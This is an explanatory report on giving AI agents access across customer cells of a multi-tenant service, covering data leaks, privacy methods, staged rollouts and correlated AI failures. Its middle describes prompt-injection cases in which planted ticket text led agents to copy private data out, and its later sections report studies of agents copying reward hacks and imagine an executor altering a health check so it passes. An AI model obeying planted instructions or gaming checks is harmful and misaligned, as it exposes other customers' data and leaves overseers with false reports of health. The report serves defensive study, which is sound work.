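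If two people must approve a change for each of 100 cells, and each spends three minutes per cell, the reviews take ten hours of work in total, and the reviewers may no longer be reading carefully by the 70th cell. Approving a whole wave at once would save most of that time but let a single mistake affect every cell in the wave.

Companies can apply the same rule to an agent. AWS's directed actions already require one operator's approval for each change, and companies could make a coordinator wait for two. The remaining difference is who investigates the problem and writes the plan. If people do it, they bring their own understanding to the approval. If the agent does it, the reviewers may see only the evidence it chose to include.

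### Redesigning the task

The most thorough way to avoid a coordinator is to remove the need for cross-cell access. Analytics that needs only each cell's totals already works without such access. The hard case in incident response is a stolen credential that works in every cell, and it arises only if somebody issues such a credential. If each cell has its own credentials, stored separately, a thief has to steal them one cell at a time, and each cell can revoke its own.

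Some Stryker products had this kind of separation. Its BACS Assure application exchanges no data with Stryker's internal systems, so the attackers who controlled Intune had no connection to follow. But separation can be less complete than it looks. Another product, Vocera Ease, ran on AWS and kept working, though it used Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. The March attack didn't affect that service, but a flaw like the one Mollema found might have.

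Migration is harder to avoid. The company can reduce the number of moves by giving a fast-growing tenant its own cell from the start, which AWS says a surprising number of customers will pay for, and by placing new tenants in cells with plenty of room. But AWS expects that systems that store customer data will almost certainly have to move some customers when cells are added or removed, and it advises building a way to do this from the first day.

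The tenant could authorize each remaining move itself. Tenant 731's administrator would log in to cell 12, export the tenant's invoices and import them into a new, empty space in cell 47. The administrator's login would cover one tenant's data in two cells, so a thief who stole it couldn't touch the other 4,999 tenants. The company would still have to change the routing entry and persuade the customer to do work that the company used to do. That might be reasonable for a large customer with its own IT staff, but probably not for a small shop.

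## Does reading across customers do harm by itself?

An agent that can only read the invoices in all 100 cells can't delete any of them, but it can show one tenant's invoices to another. Such leaks happen when somebody tricks the agent or when the software connecting it to the data has a bug. Supporters of read-only access tend to play them down. Even an agent that leaks nothing may break a contract or a privacy law just by reading the data.

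### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent into giving away data if the agent has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an outsider may have written
- a way to send information out

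Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft, because the thief needs private data to steal, outsiders' text to carry instructions to the agent, and a channel for receiving the data.

Logs, support tickets and database rows from many tenants meet the first two conditions at once. An error log may contain the memo line of the invoice that caused the error, and a login log may contain whatever somebody typed as a username. The same files hold other tenants' names, addresses and amounts.

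The more tenants an agent reads, the more tenants' data a planted instruction can expose. If an agent reads only tenant 731's records and tenant 731 has planted an instruction in them, the agent has no other tenant's data to leak. Some risk remains, because tenant 731's own customers could still send it hostile text. An agent that reads all of cell 12 exposes the other 49 tenants in that cell, and one that reads every cell exposes the other 4,999.

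A read-only role doesn't necessarily remove the third condition. Willison's examples of channels for sending data out include a web request, an image that loads from another site, and a link that a person clicks. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but the address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. AWS's agent also writes to tickets, which are another channel if a tenant can open them.

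Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the channel instead. The invoicing company could do this by cutting off the agent's internet access and sending its reports somewhere no tenant can see. That would suit an agent that investigates faults for engineers, but not one that answers customers' tickets.

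### Tricked agents and broken boundaries

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated such a leak with Supabase, a database hosting service. In the demonstration, a developer asked an AI coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the assistant used a role that bypassed *row-level security*, the database rules that limit each user to certain rows. One ticket contained an attacker's instructions to copy private data into a text field that the attacker could see (Supabase, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, 2025).

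The demonstration involved no theft from real customers. It also depended on write access, because the assistant passed the data out by writing it to the database. A read-only connection would have closed that channel, though not any others the assistant had. The assistant would have had much less to copy if its database role had been subject to the row-level rules.

The security team Cato CTRL showed a similar problem with Atlassian's MCP connector, which lets AI tools work with the company's project and support software. *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a scenario in which an outsider submits a ticket, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the tool follows the outsider's instructions with the employee's privileges.

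A bug in Asana's MCP connector could have shown customers' data to users in other organizations without anyone misleading a model. Asana, which sells project management software, introduced the optional connector in early May 2025 and found the bug on June 4, after it had been live for about a month. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana took the connector offline from June 5 to 17 and reset every connection. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's disclosure, notes that the type of access each user had limited the exposure.

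Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud services, has also had a flaw of this kind. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on April 2, attributes it to improper authentication, meaning that the service did not properly check who was connecting. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) credits the discovery to Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave AI, who described how an outsider could watch the agent at work, including its exchanges with users.

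The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity, based on a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on customers' ability to use their systems or on the accuracy of their data. This suggests that reading across customers can do serious harm by itself. MITRE lists no known exploitation, so this was an exposure rather than a confirmed theft.

Microsoft describes several independent protections for the agent, including separation between customers and an isolated virtual machine where each agent runs its tools. The April flaw was in the gateway that carries live messages, so isolating the machines would not by itself have stopped an eavesdropper. A second flaw, in August, had a severity score of 9.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) attributes it to missing authorization, which let someone with legitimate access gain more privileges. The published description does not indicate that those privileges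 extended to other customers.

These two kinds of leak need different remedies. Programmers can fix an isolation bug completely once they find it, as Asana presumably did, but an instruction planted in a ticket exploits the way models work. Closing the channel to the outside doesn't stop an isolation bug from leaking data, because the faulty software itself delivers the data to the wrong customer. Limiting what the agent and its connector can read, for instance to a single cell, helps with both.

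### Minimum group sizes

Cross-customer analytics needs information from every cell, but the people asking usually want totals and trends. The simplest protection is a minimum group size. The invoicing company might publish figures on bakeries' overdue debts only if the group has at least ten bakeries.

A minimum group size can still leave a single customer's figures exposed. Suppose 51 bakeries owe $84,000 on Monday, one leaves the service, and the remaining 50 owe $81,500 on Tuesday. If nothing else has changed, the bakery that left owed $2,500, although both groups are well above the minimum. Readers can also work out a hidden group by elimination. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if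 the company hides that category for being too small.

An attacker can also fill a group with fake members. If the minimum group size is ten, somebody who opens nine fake bakery accounts needs only one real bakery to reach it, and can then subtract the nine invented debts from the total to find the real bakery's debt. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues therefore consider minimum sizes suitable only where customers are willing to trust the operator of the system (*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, 2025).

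### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to a result, so that nobody can tell with much confidence whether a particular record was in the data. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the standard definition:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, M is the calculation including its noise, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

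Suppose a rival wants to know whether tenant 731 is behind on its taxes, and already knows that exactly 40 other tenants are. An exact count would reveal the answer, because it would be 41 if tenant 731 is behind and 40 if it isn't. So the company adds a random whole number to the count. Zero is the most likely number, and each step away from zero makes a number e (about 2.72) times less likely. This gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.

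| Published count | Chance if tenant 731 is up to date | Chance if tenant 731 is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 41 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 42 | 6.3% | 17.0% |

In every row, the larger chance is about 2.72 times the smaller, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. A rival whose suspicion started at 10% should raise it to only about 23% after seeing a count of 41. The published count is within three of the truth 97% of the time. An error of three hardly matters in a count of 400, but it makes a count of two useless.

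Each further answer reduces privacy, because a rival can average the noise away. The values of ε add up, so ten answers at ε = 1 have a combined limit of e^10, or about 22,000, compared with 2.72 for one answer. Operators therefore cap the total ε, and this cap is called a *privacy budget*. The cap is awkward for an AI agent, which might ask hundreds of questions in one investigation.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the privacy budget only once. Their system, SHIP, classifies the records and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics. Anyone can then query that table any number of times without further loss of privacy. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, SHIP answered factual questions more accurately than the best earlier method, by 12.7 percentage points on average. An agent could explore such a table without access to any real invoices.

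The definition protects one record, and the operator has to decide what a record is. If each invoice is a record, a tenant with 1,000 invoices gets very little protection, so the invoicing company should count everything belonging to one tenant as a single record. It also has to cap each tenant's contribution. Otherwise, if one tenant could owe $2 million, the noise added to the total debt would have to be large enough to hide $2 million. A cap of $10,000 needs far less noise, but it understates the total if some tenants owe more.

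Even the choice of cap can reveal private data. Google's system aims to set the cap at roughly the 83rd percentile of contributions. Cheu and colleagues show that if the system calculated this percentile exactly, an attacker who mixed one person's record with 99 invented ones could work out that person's secret. The system therefore estimates the cap with differential privacy too, using a separate portion of the data.

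Differential privacy can't help with questions about individuals. A search for one fraudster with accounts in several cells is meant to single somebody out, which the added noise prevents. Rare problems are also hard to find, because the noise may hide a category with very few records.

### Calculations inside each cell

The invoicing company can also leave the data where it is and have a program in each cell return only totals. To sort support tickets by topic, a model inside the cell can read each ticket separately and return one label from a fixed list. A hostile ticket could then be mislabeled, but it couldn't pull in another tenant's data.

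A cell's total can still reveal too much, because some cells may hold a single large tenant, and the total is then that tenant's own figure. *Secure aggregation* hides the separate totals from the center. In a simple version, cell 12 has 400 overdue invoices and cell 47 has 250. The two cells share a secret random number, 9,137. Cell 12 adds it and sends 9,537, while cell 47 subtracts it and sends −8,887. Neither number reveals a cell's count by itself, but they add up to the correct total of 650. With 100 cells, the center learns only the grand total. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a system that combines cryptographic aggregation with protected hardware, so that Google obtains only anonymized results about a whole population.

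Secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent someone from comparing Monday's total with Tuesday's, so the result still needs noise. If each cell adds its own noise, the company doesn't have to trust anyone outside the cells, but the errors accumulate. With the noise in the table, the typical error is about 1.4 in one count and about 14 in the sum of 100 noisy counts. For a count of several hundred tenants, that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

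### Two working systems

Anthropic and Google both use language models to analyze how people use their AI products, and they protect users in quite different ways.

Anthropic's system is Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. One model summarizes each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of privacy protection. Two are instructions to the summarizing and describing models to leave out private information. Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains something private. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

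Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its free-text descriptions make differential privacy difficult to apply. Tamkin and colleagues relied on testing instead and found no private information in the groups from 5,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports a larger trial in which three outside research teams each studied about 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results, after staff had reviewed every group. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

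*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that extracted private facts from a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in it. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, a more cautious version succeeded for only 2%, but every disease it named was correct.

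Anthropic considers planting impractical on its real service. An attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have both the motive and the inside knowledge. (Kairouz also works on Google's competing system.) Anthropic's defense is plausible for its own service, but it would protect the invoicing company much less. That company has only 5,000 tenants and doesn't sample, so anyone who opens a few accounts can be sure their text is in the data.

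Google's system does have a mathematical guarantee. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service releases the decryption key only to programs on that list. The service and the programs run in *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer that encrypt their memory and can prove which software they are running.
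3. A small Gemma model assigns the transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. Another program counts the topics and adds noise. Google's analysts see only the noisy counts.

The guarantee holds for any question the analysts put to the model, even one designed to single out a user. The model handles one upload at a time, and the system resets it afterward, so text in one transcript can't influence how the model reads another. This makes the design resistant to prompt injection across users. Outsiders can inspect the published code and check that it is the code Google runs.

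The counting step resembles calculating inside each cell. Several machines each add up part of the data and send encrypted partial sums to one machine that combines them and adds the noise.

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through *side channels*, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. They also assume that the hardware maker and Google don't work together against users, and outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 per user, as do slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference. But the system Cheu and colleagues describe protects each upload separately, so a user gets the same protection as a single upload only if the phone's upload schedule prevents several of that user's uploads from counting toward one result.

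Google's analysts get a count of topics, while Anthropic's get written descriptions of patterns that nobody thought to ask about. *Urania* (2025), a Google design, is meant to provide both. It applies differential privacy when it groups conversations and picks out keywords, before a model writes the summaries (Knop and Liu, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, 2025). Google's counts suit the invoicing company better because it mostly wants numbers.

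### Limits in law and contracts

Technical protection doesn't give a company permission to read its tenants' data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as a customer's name on an invoice. The tenant usually decides what this information is for, and the invoicing company is a *processor*, which may handle it only on the tenant's documented instructions. Reading tenant 731's invoices to fix that tenant's billing fault is part of the service, but reading them to solve tenant 802's problem, or to build a product that compares tenants, may well fall outside those instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes takes on the legal responsibilities of the party that decides what the data is for, and may also breach its contract.

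A price list isn't personal data, so its protection depends mainly on the contract and trade-secret law. Anthropic includes this risk in the same appendix, where it treats the exposure of a company's unannounced product plans as a harm to prevent.

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. The European Commission must have approved the destination, or the parties need safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Letting a separate company abroad view the data remotely can count as a transfer even if the files stay in Ireland. An agent could easily cause a transfer by accident, for instance by quoting a line from an Irish log in a ticket that an American contractor opens. The GDPR's restrictions still apply if the company exempts the agent from its own region restrictions.

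Anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, so they can cross borders and be used for other customers unless a contract forbids it. Anthropic checks its releases against three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. A total for a cell containing only one self-employed tenant would fail. Producing an anonymous total is itself a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for that step too.

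The two working systems don't settle whether a company may analyze its business customers' data like this. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises never to analyze a specific customer's behavior, and it left business customers out of both the original Clio study and the 2026 trial with outside researchers. Tamkin and colleagues say they excluded them because they were interested in individual use, but leaving them out also avoids the problem of instructions from business customers. Google's Recorder analysis covers only people who switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The invoicing company could ask its tenants for similar consent. The program in each cell would then have to skip the tenants who refused, because a credential for the whole cell also opens their records.

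## Do faults show up in the first cells?

Changing one cell first protects the others only if that cell shows signs of trouble. Often it does, as when Google took crashing services off its Arm machines during early testing. But in three outages documented by the companies involved, the early stages either looked healthy or showed the problem too late. Companies rarely publish reports on faults found in the first cell, so these cases don't show how often early warning fails. They are still useful because it failed for a different reason in each.

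### Google Cloud: a staged release and an unstaged record

Google runs a program called Service Control that checks requests to its cloud services, for example whether a customer has used up a quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database of policies. Google's incident report on the outage of June 12, 2025, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives this sequence:

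1. On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code crashed if a policy had blank fields. It ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release, so every region looked healthy.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database.
3. The database copied the change to every region within seconds, because quotas apply worldwide.
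4. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.
5. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the new check everywhere.

Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting programs overloaded its database.

The new code contained a *latent fault*, which does nothing until a later event triggers it. The trigger came two weeks after the release, and a longer wait without it wouldn't have revealed the fault. Google could have exposed the fault in one region by staging the policy change, but it didn't.

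ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, found that services failed unevenly. Some regions still answered requests to Fitbit normally while others returned errors or nothing. By Google's account, the faulty record was already in every region, so the first regional failure would have come too late as a warning.

Google says it would have caught the fault in testing if it had put the new check behind a feature switch and turned it on gradually. It also promised to copy global data in steps, even data the business wants everywhere almost instantly.

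A fault can also stay hidden because only certain requests trigger it. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models caused trouble only for specific requests. Those requests overloaded the filter, and customers saw errors for nearly two hours. The fault could easily have stayed hidden in a small first wave that received none of those requests.

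### Atlassian: a trial run with the right list

Atlassian makes Jira and other project management software. Each customer has a *site*, which holds all the Atlassian products it uses. In 2022 the company wanted to delete one outdated app from customers' sites, and its engineers already had a script for this. According to Atlassian's review (2022), one team should have given another the app's ID on each site but gave it the sites' IDs instead. The deletion service accepted both kinds of ID, and if it received a site's ID, it deleted the whole site.

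The script went through three checks first:

- **Peer review.** Colleagues checked which service the script called and how, but not what the IDs referred to.
- **A test environment.** The customers' IDs didn't exist there, so the test couldn't reveal that they were wrong.
- **A trial on 30 real sites.** It deleted the app and nothing else. The IDs for these 30 sites dated from before the mix-up, so they were correct.

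The trial tested the script but not the list that Atlassian was about to give it. An agent working through cells can make the same mistake if it tests its method in cell 1 and then takes the details for the other 99 from a different source.

The main run began at 07:38 UTC on April 5 and finished at 08:01. It deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, one after another, at about 38 sites a minute. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert because the deletions went through a standard procedure. The first customer complained at 07:46, when the script had deleted roughly 300 sites. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17, 16 minutes after the script finished.

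A half-hour pause after the first nine sites (1%) might have saved nearly all the others. But many of the affected sites were inactive, free or small, so customers on the first nine might not have noticed anything in that time. Those who did would have had trouble reporting it, because Atlassian's usual support form required a valid site address and theirs no longer existed.

The deletions took 23 minutes, but restoration took up to 14 days. Atlassian had backups and could restore a single site, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds into a system that other customers were still using. Its first method had about 70 steps and took about 48 hours for each batch of sites. A second method, which reused the old IDs, took about 12 hours a site. Customers lost at most five minutes of data, but the earlier wave arithmetic was based on the assumption that rolling back repairs the harm, and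 it doesn't account for a restoration this slow.

Atlassian promised to make all such deletions reversible for a period, to try them on its own sites first, and to test restoration before deleting anything. Within a few months, it had also reduced the number of services that could make these deletions.

### Cloudflare: an alarm after 17 minutes

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called *prefixes*. Cloudflare announces these blocks to other networks so that the customers' traffic reaches Cloudflare. Customers regularly asked to have blocks removed, and engineers did this by hand. After its outages in late 2025, the company began replacing risky manual work with automation, including a new clean-up task to handle these requested removals.

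According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the task should have requested only the blocks marked for deletion, but it left the value of that filter empty. The address database returned all 4,306 customer blocks, so the task began deleting them in sequence. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a block, but not a program removing blocks without a customer's request. The sample data in its test environment was also inadequate.

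In 50 minutes the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, or 22 a minute. If the pace was steady, the damage grew like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Blocks withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 17:56 | The task starts | 0 |
| 18:13 | First alarm | About 374 |
| 18:21 | Cloudflare calls in the responsible team | About 550 |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the task | About 1,100 |

The first 1% would have been 43 blocks, which the task withdrew in about two minutes. If it had then waited until somebody noticed the problem, about 1,057 blocks (96% of those affected) would have stayed online.

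But a pause would have helped only if it was long enough and the first 43 blocks included something that would set off an alarm. A ten-minute pause would have ended at about 18:08, five minutes before the actual alarm. That alarm came from one.one.one.one, the website for Cloudflare's public address-lookup service. If the task reached that site's addresses only in its tenth minute, a pause in the second minute would have kept the site running, and the alarm would not have gone off. In a random order, any particular block has only a 1% chance of being in the first 1%. Cloudflare could avoid relying on luck by putting a closely watched site of its own in the first batch.

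Stopping the task sooner after the alarm would also have helped, since about two thirds of the withdrawals happened in the 33 minutes between the alarm and the end of the task. Cloudflare plans an automatic stop that triggers when a program withdraws or deletes blocks too quickly or too widely, which wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a broken website.

### When every cell hides the same fault

With waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 cells, a fault that each affected cell reveals half the time harms about 3.5 cells on average. That result assumes that the cells reveal it independently of each other. Suppose instead that all 100 cells have the same blind spot. Half of all faulty changes show up in the first cell, and the other half show up in no cell until some event triggers them everywhere, as at Google. The average becomes

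0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 cells

In both versions, the first cell reveals a faulty change half the time, so a company can't tell from its record of first cells alone which version describes its system. With the shared blind spot, a faulty change still reaches an average of 50.5 cells even when the work goes strictly one cell at a time, compared with 2.0 if the cells are independent.

A shared blind spot also makes a long run of healthy cells less reassuring. Suppose 10% of the invoicing company's changes are faulty. With or without a shared blind spot, the chance that the current change is faulty falls to 5.3% after one healthy cell. After 20 healthy cells, it is about one in nine million if the cells are independent, but still 5.3% if they share the blind spot.

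A real system probably has some of each kind of fault. If a share *s* of faulty changes stays hidden in every cell and the rest behave as in the original calculation, the average harm from the four waves is

(1 − s) × 3.5 + s × 100

| Faulty changes hidden in every cell | Cells harmed, waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 | Cells harmed, strictly one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
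| 5% | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 21.6 |

When 10% of faulty changes are hidden, they cause about three quarters of the harm from the four waves. The invoicing company would then gain more from reducing the number of hidden faults than from adding waves.

### Do AI executors share blind spots?

A script makes the same mistake in every cell. AI executors could in principle do better, because each works out its own steps, so a mistake in cell 1 might not recur in cell 2. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether AI systems fail on the same problems.

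In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, combining five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions. The 48 that passed 200 test cases ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

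Many of the shared failures had the same cause. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

The 200 test cases were a kind of first cell. A program that fails on 420 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests, so faults this rare usually went undetected.

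Diversity still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the overlap on 224 programming problems with 12 models. If two programs fail *F₁* and *F₂* of *T* tests independently, they should share

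F₁ × F₂ / T

failures on average. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should therefore share 1.2. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than this formula predicts. On unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, the figure was 72%. This is bad news for staged changes, since unusual inputs are also the ones a small first cell is least likely to receive.

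Changing the instructions hardly affected the overlap in failures. Using different models reduced it, but the failures were still not independent. When five programs voted, they achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% if all five came from the same model. A hundred executors running one model with slightly different prompts are therefore likely to make many of the same mistakes.

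The models in that study are weak by current standards, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so the effect of capability isn't settled. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

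None of these studies had agents change live systems. Each executor also sees its own cell's logs and error messages, so executors' mistakes might vary more than mistakes on identical questions. Still, executors for a fleet-wide change will usually run the same model with the same instructions, and both make shared mistakes more likely.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Executors that make different mistakes at first can also learn the same mistake from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

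In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The results for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several of these experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
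| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where the next agent could read and copy it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

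Whether a fault shows up also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents through shared code and memory, but in its experiments an earlier Claude model often copied the cheating and GPT-5.5 almost never did. A company therefore can't assume that one developer's models are immune.

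Both studies used programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The strength of that effect is unclear because the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

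In a staged change, cheating on a health check would hide the faults that the first cells are meant to reveal. Suppose the new version makes cell 1 fail a health check, and the executor there alters the check until it passes. The record then lists cell 1 as healthy. If the other executors can read what it did, some may do the same, and the company will have many false reports of healthy cells, all with the same cause.

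Starting a fresh executor in each cell should help. In Vaid's experiments, agents continuing in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Notes can spread honest mistakes as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent writes down a faulty rule, follows it in the next task, and then derives the same rule again from the record of what it did. Deleting the rule doesn't end this cycle, because the record remains. The paper's alternative keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterward. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, it outperformed a memory that stored both records and rules.

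At the invoicing company, an executor could likewise derive its guidance for cell 13 from the logs of earlier cells, then discard that guidance after use. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the logs can still carry forward an old mistake or an instruction that a tenant planted.

### Making hidden faults visible

One remedy is to trigger the new code on purpose. When the invoicing company installs a new tax calculation in cell 1, it can create a test tenant there that uses the calculation and give that tenant blank fields, a very large invoice and a date in the next tax year. In the Google case, one test policy with blank fields in one region would have caused the crash before the worldwide copy did.

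The company also needs checks that don't come from whoever made the change. Atlassian's request was to remove an app and leave the site in place, so a program that tried to open each site after the deletion could have stopped the script after one site instead of 883. Cloudflare's task could have compared the number of blocks it was about to delete with the number customers had asked to remove. Neither check needs a language model or any knowledge of how the script works.

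For work by AI agents, Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes tests that the agent can't see. A second model can review the change, but this is a weaker safeguard. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A model from another company is therefore a better reviewer, and an ordinary program is better still where the result is easy to test.

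Finally, the decision to start the next wave should depend on whether customers can still do their work. An ordinary error rate can miss a disaster like Atlassian's, because a deleted tenant sends no requests and so produces no errors. If cell 12 loses one of its 50 tenants, its traffic might fall by only 2%, which looks like normal variation. The company should compare each tenant's invoices with those from the same hour last week. If a tenant has too few invoices for this comparison, a program can try to open its account every few minutes. Cloudflare plans something similar, using signals from its customers' own services to stop a dangerous change.

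These checks have to run outside the system they monitor. During Google's outage, its public status page was down too, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. A gate should therefore treat missing data as a reason to stop.

If 10% of faulty changes are hidden and these measures expose half of them, the average harm from the four waves falls from 13.1 cells to 8.3. Keeping the same checks but changing one cell at a time would reduce it only to 11.8, and each change would take 99 days to reach the last cell.

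## Can a global emergency wait for a staged change?

Staging a change relies on the cells still waiting for it being fine as they are. In an emergency, they may be exposed to attack or already broken. If outsiders can take over any server running the invoicing company's software, waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 cells on successive days leave the last 80 cells open to attack for three days. If a thief has a credential that works everywhere, revoking it in one cell first may only warn the thief.

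The opposite argument is that hurried worldwide fixes cause outages of their own.

### Attacks that start before the fix

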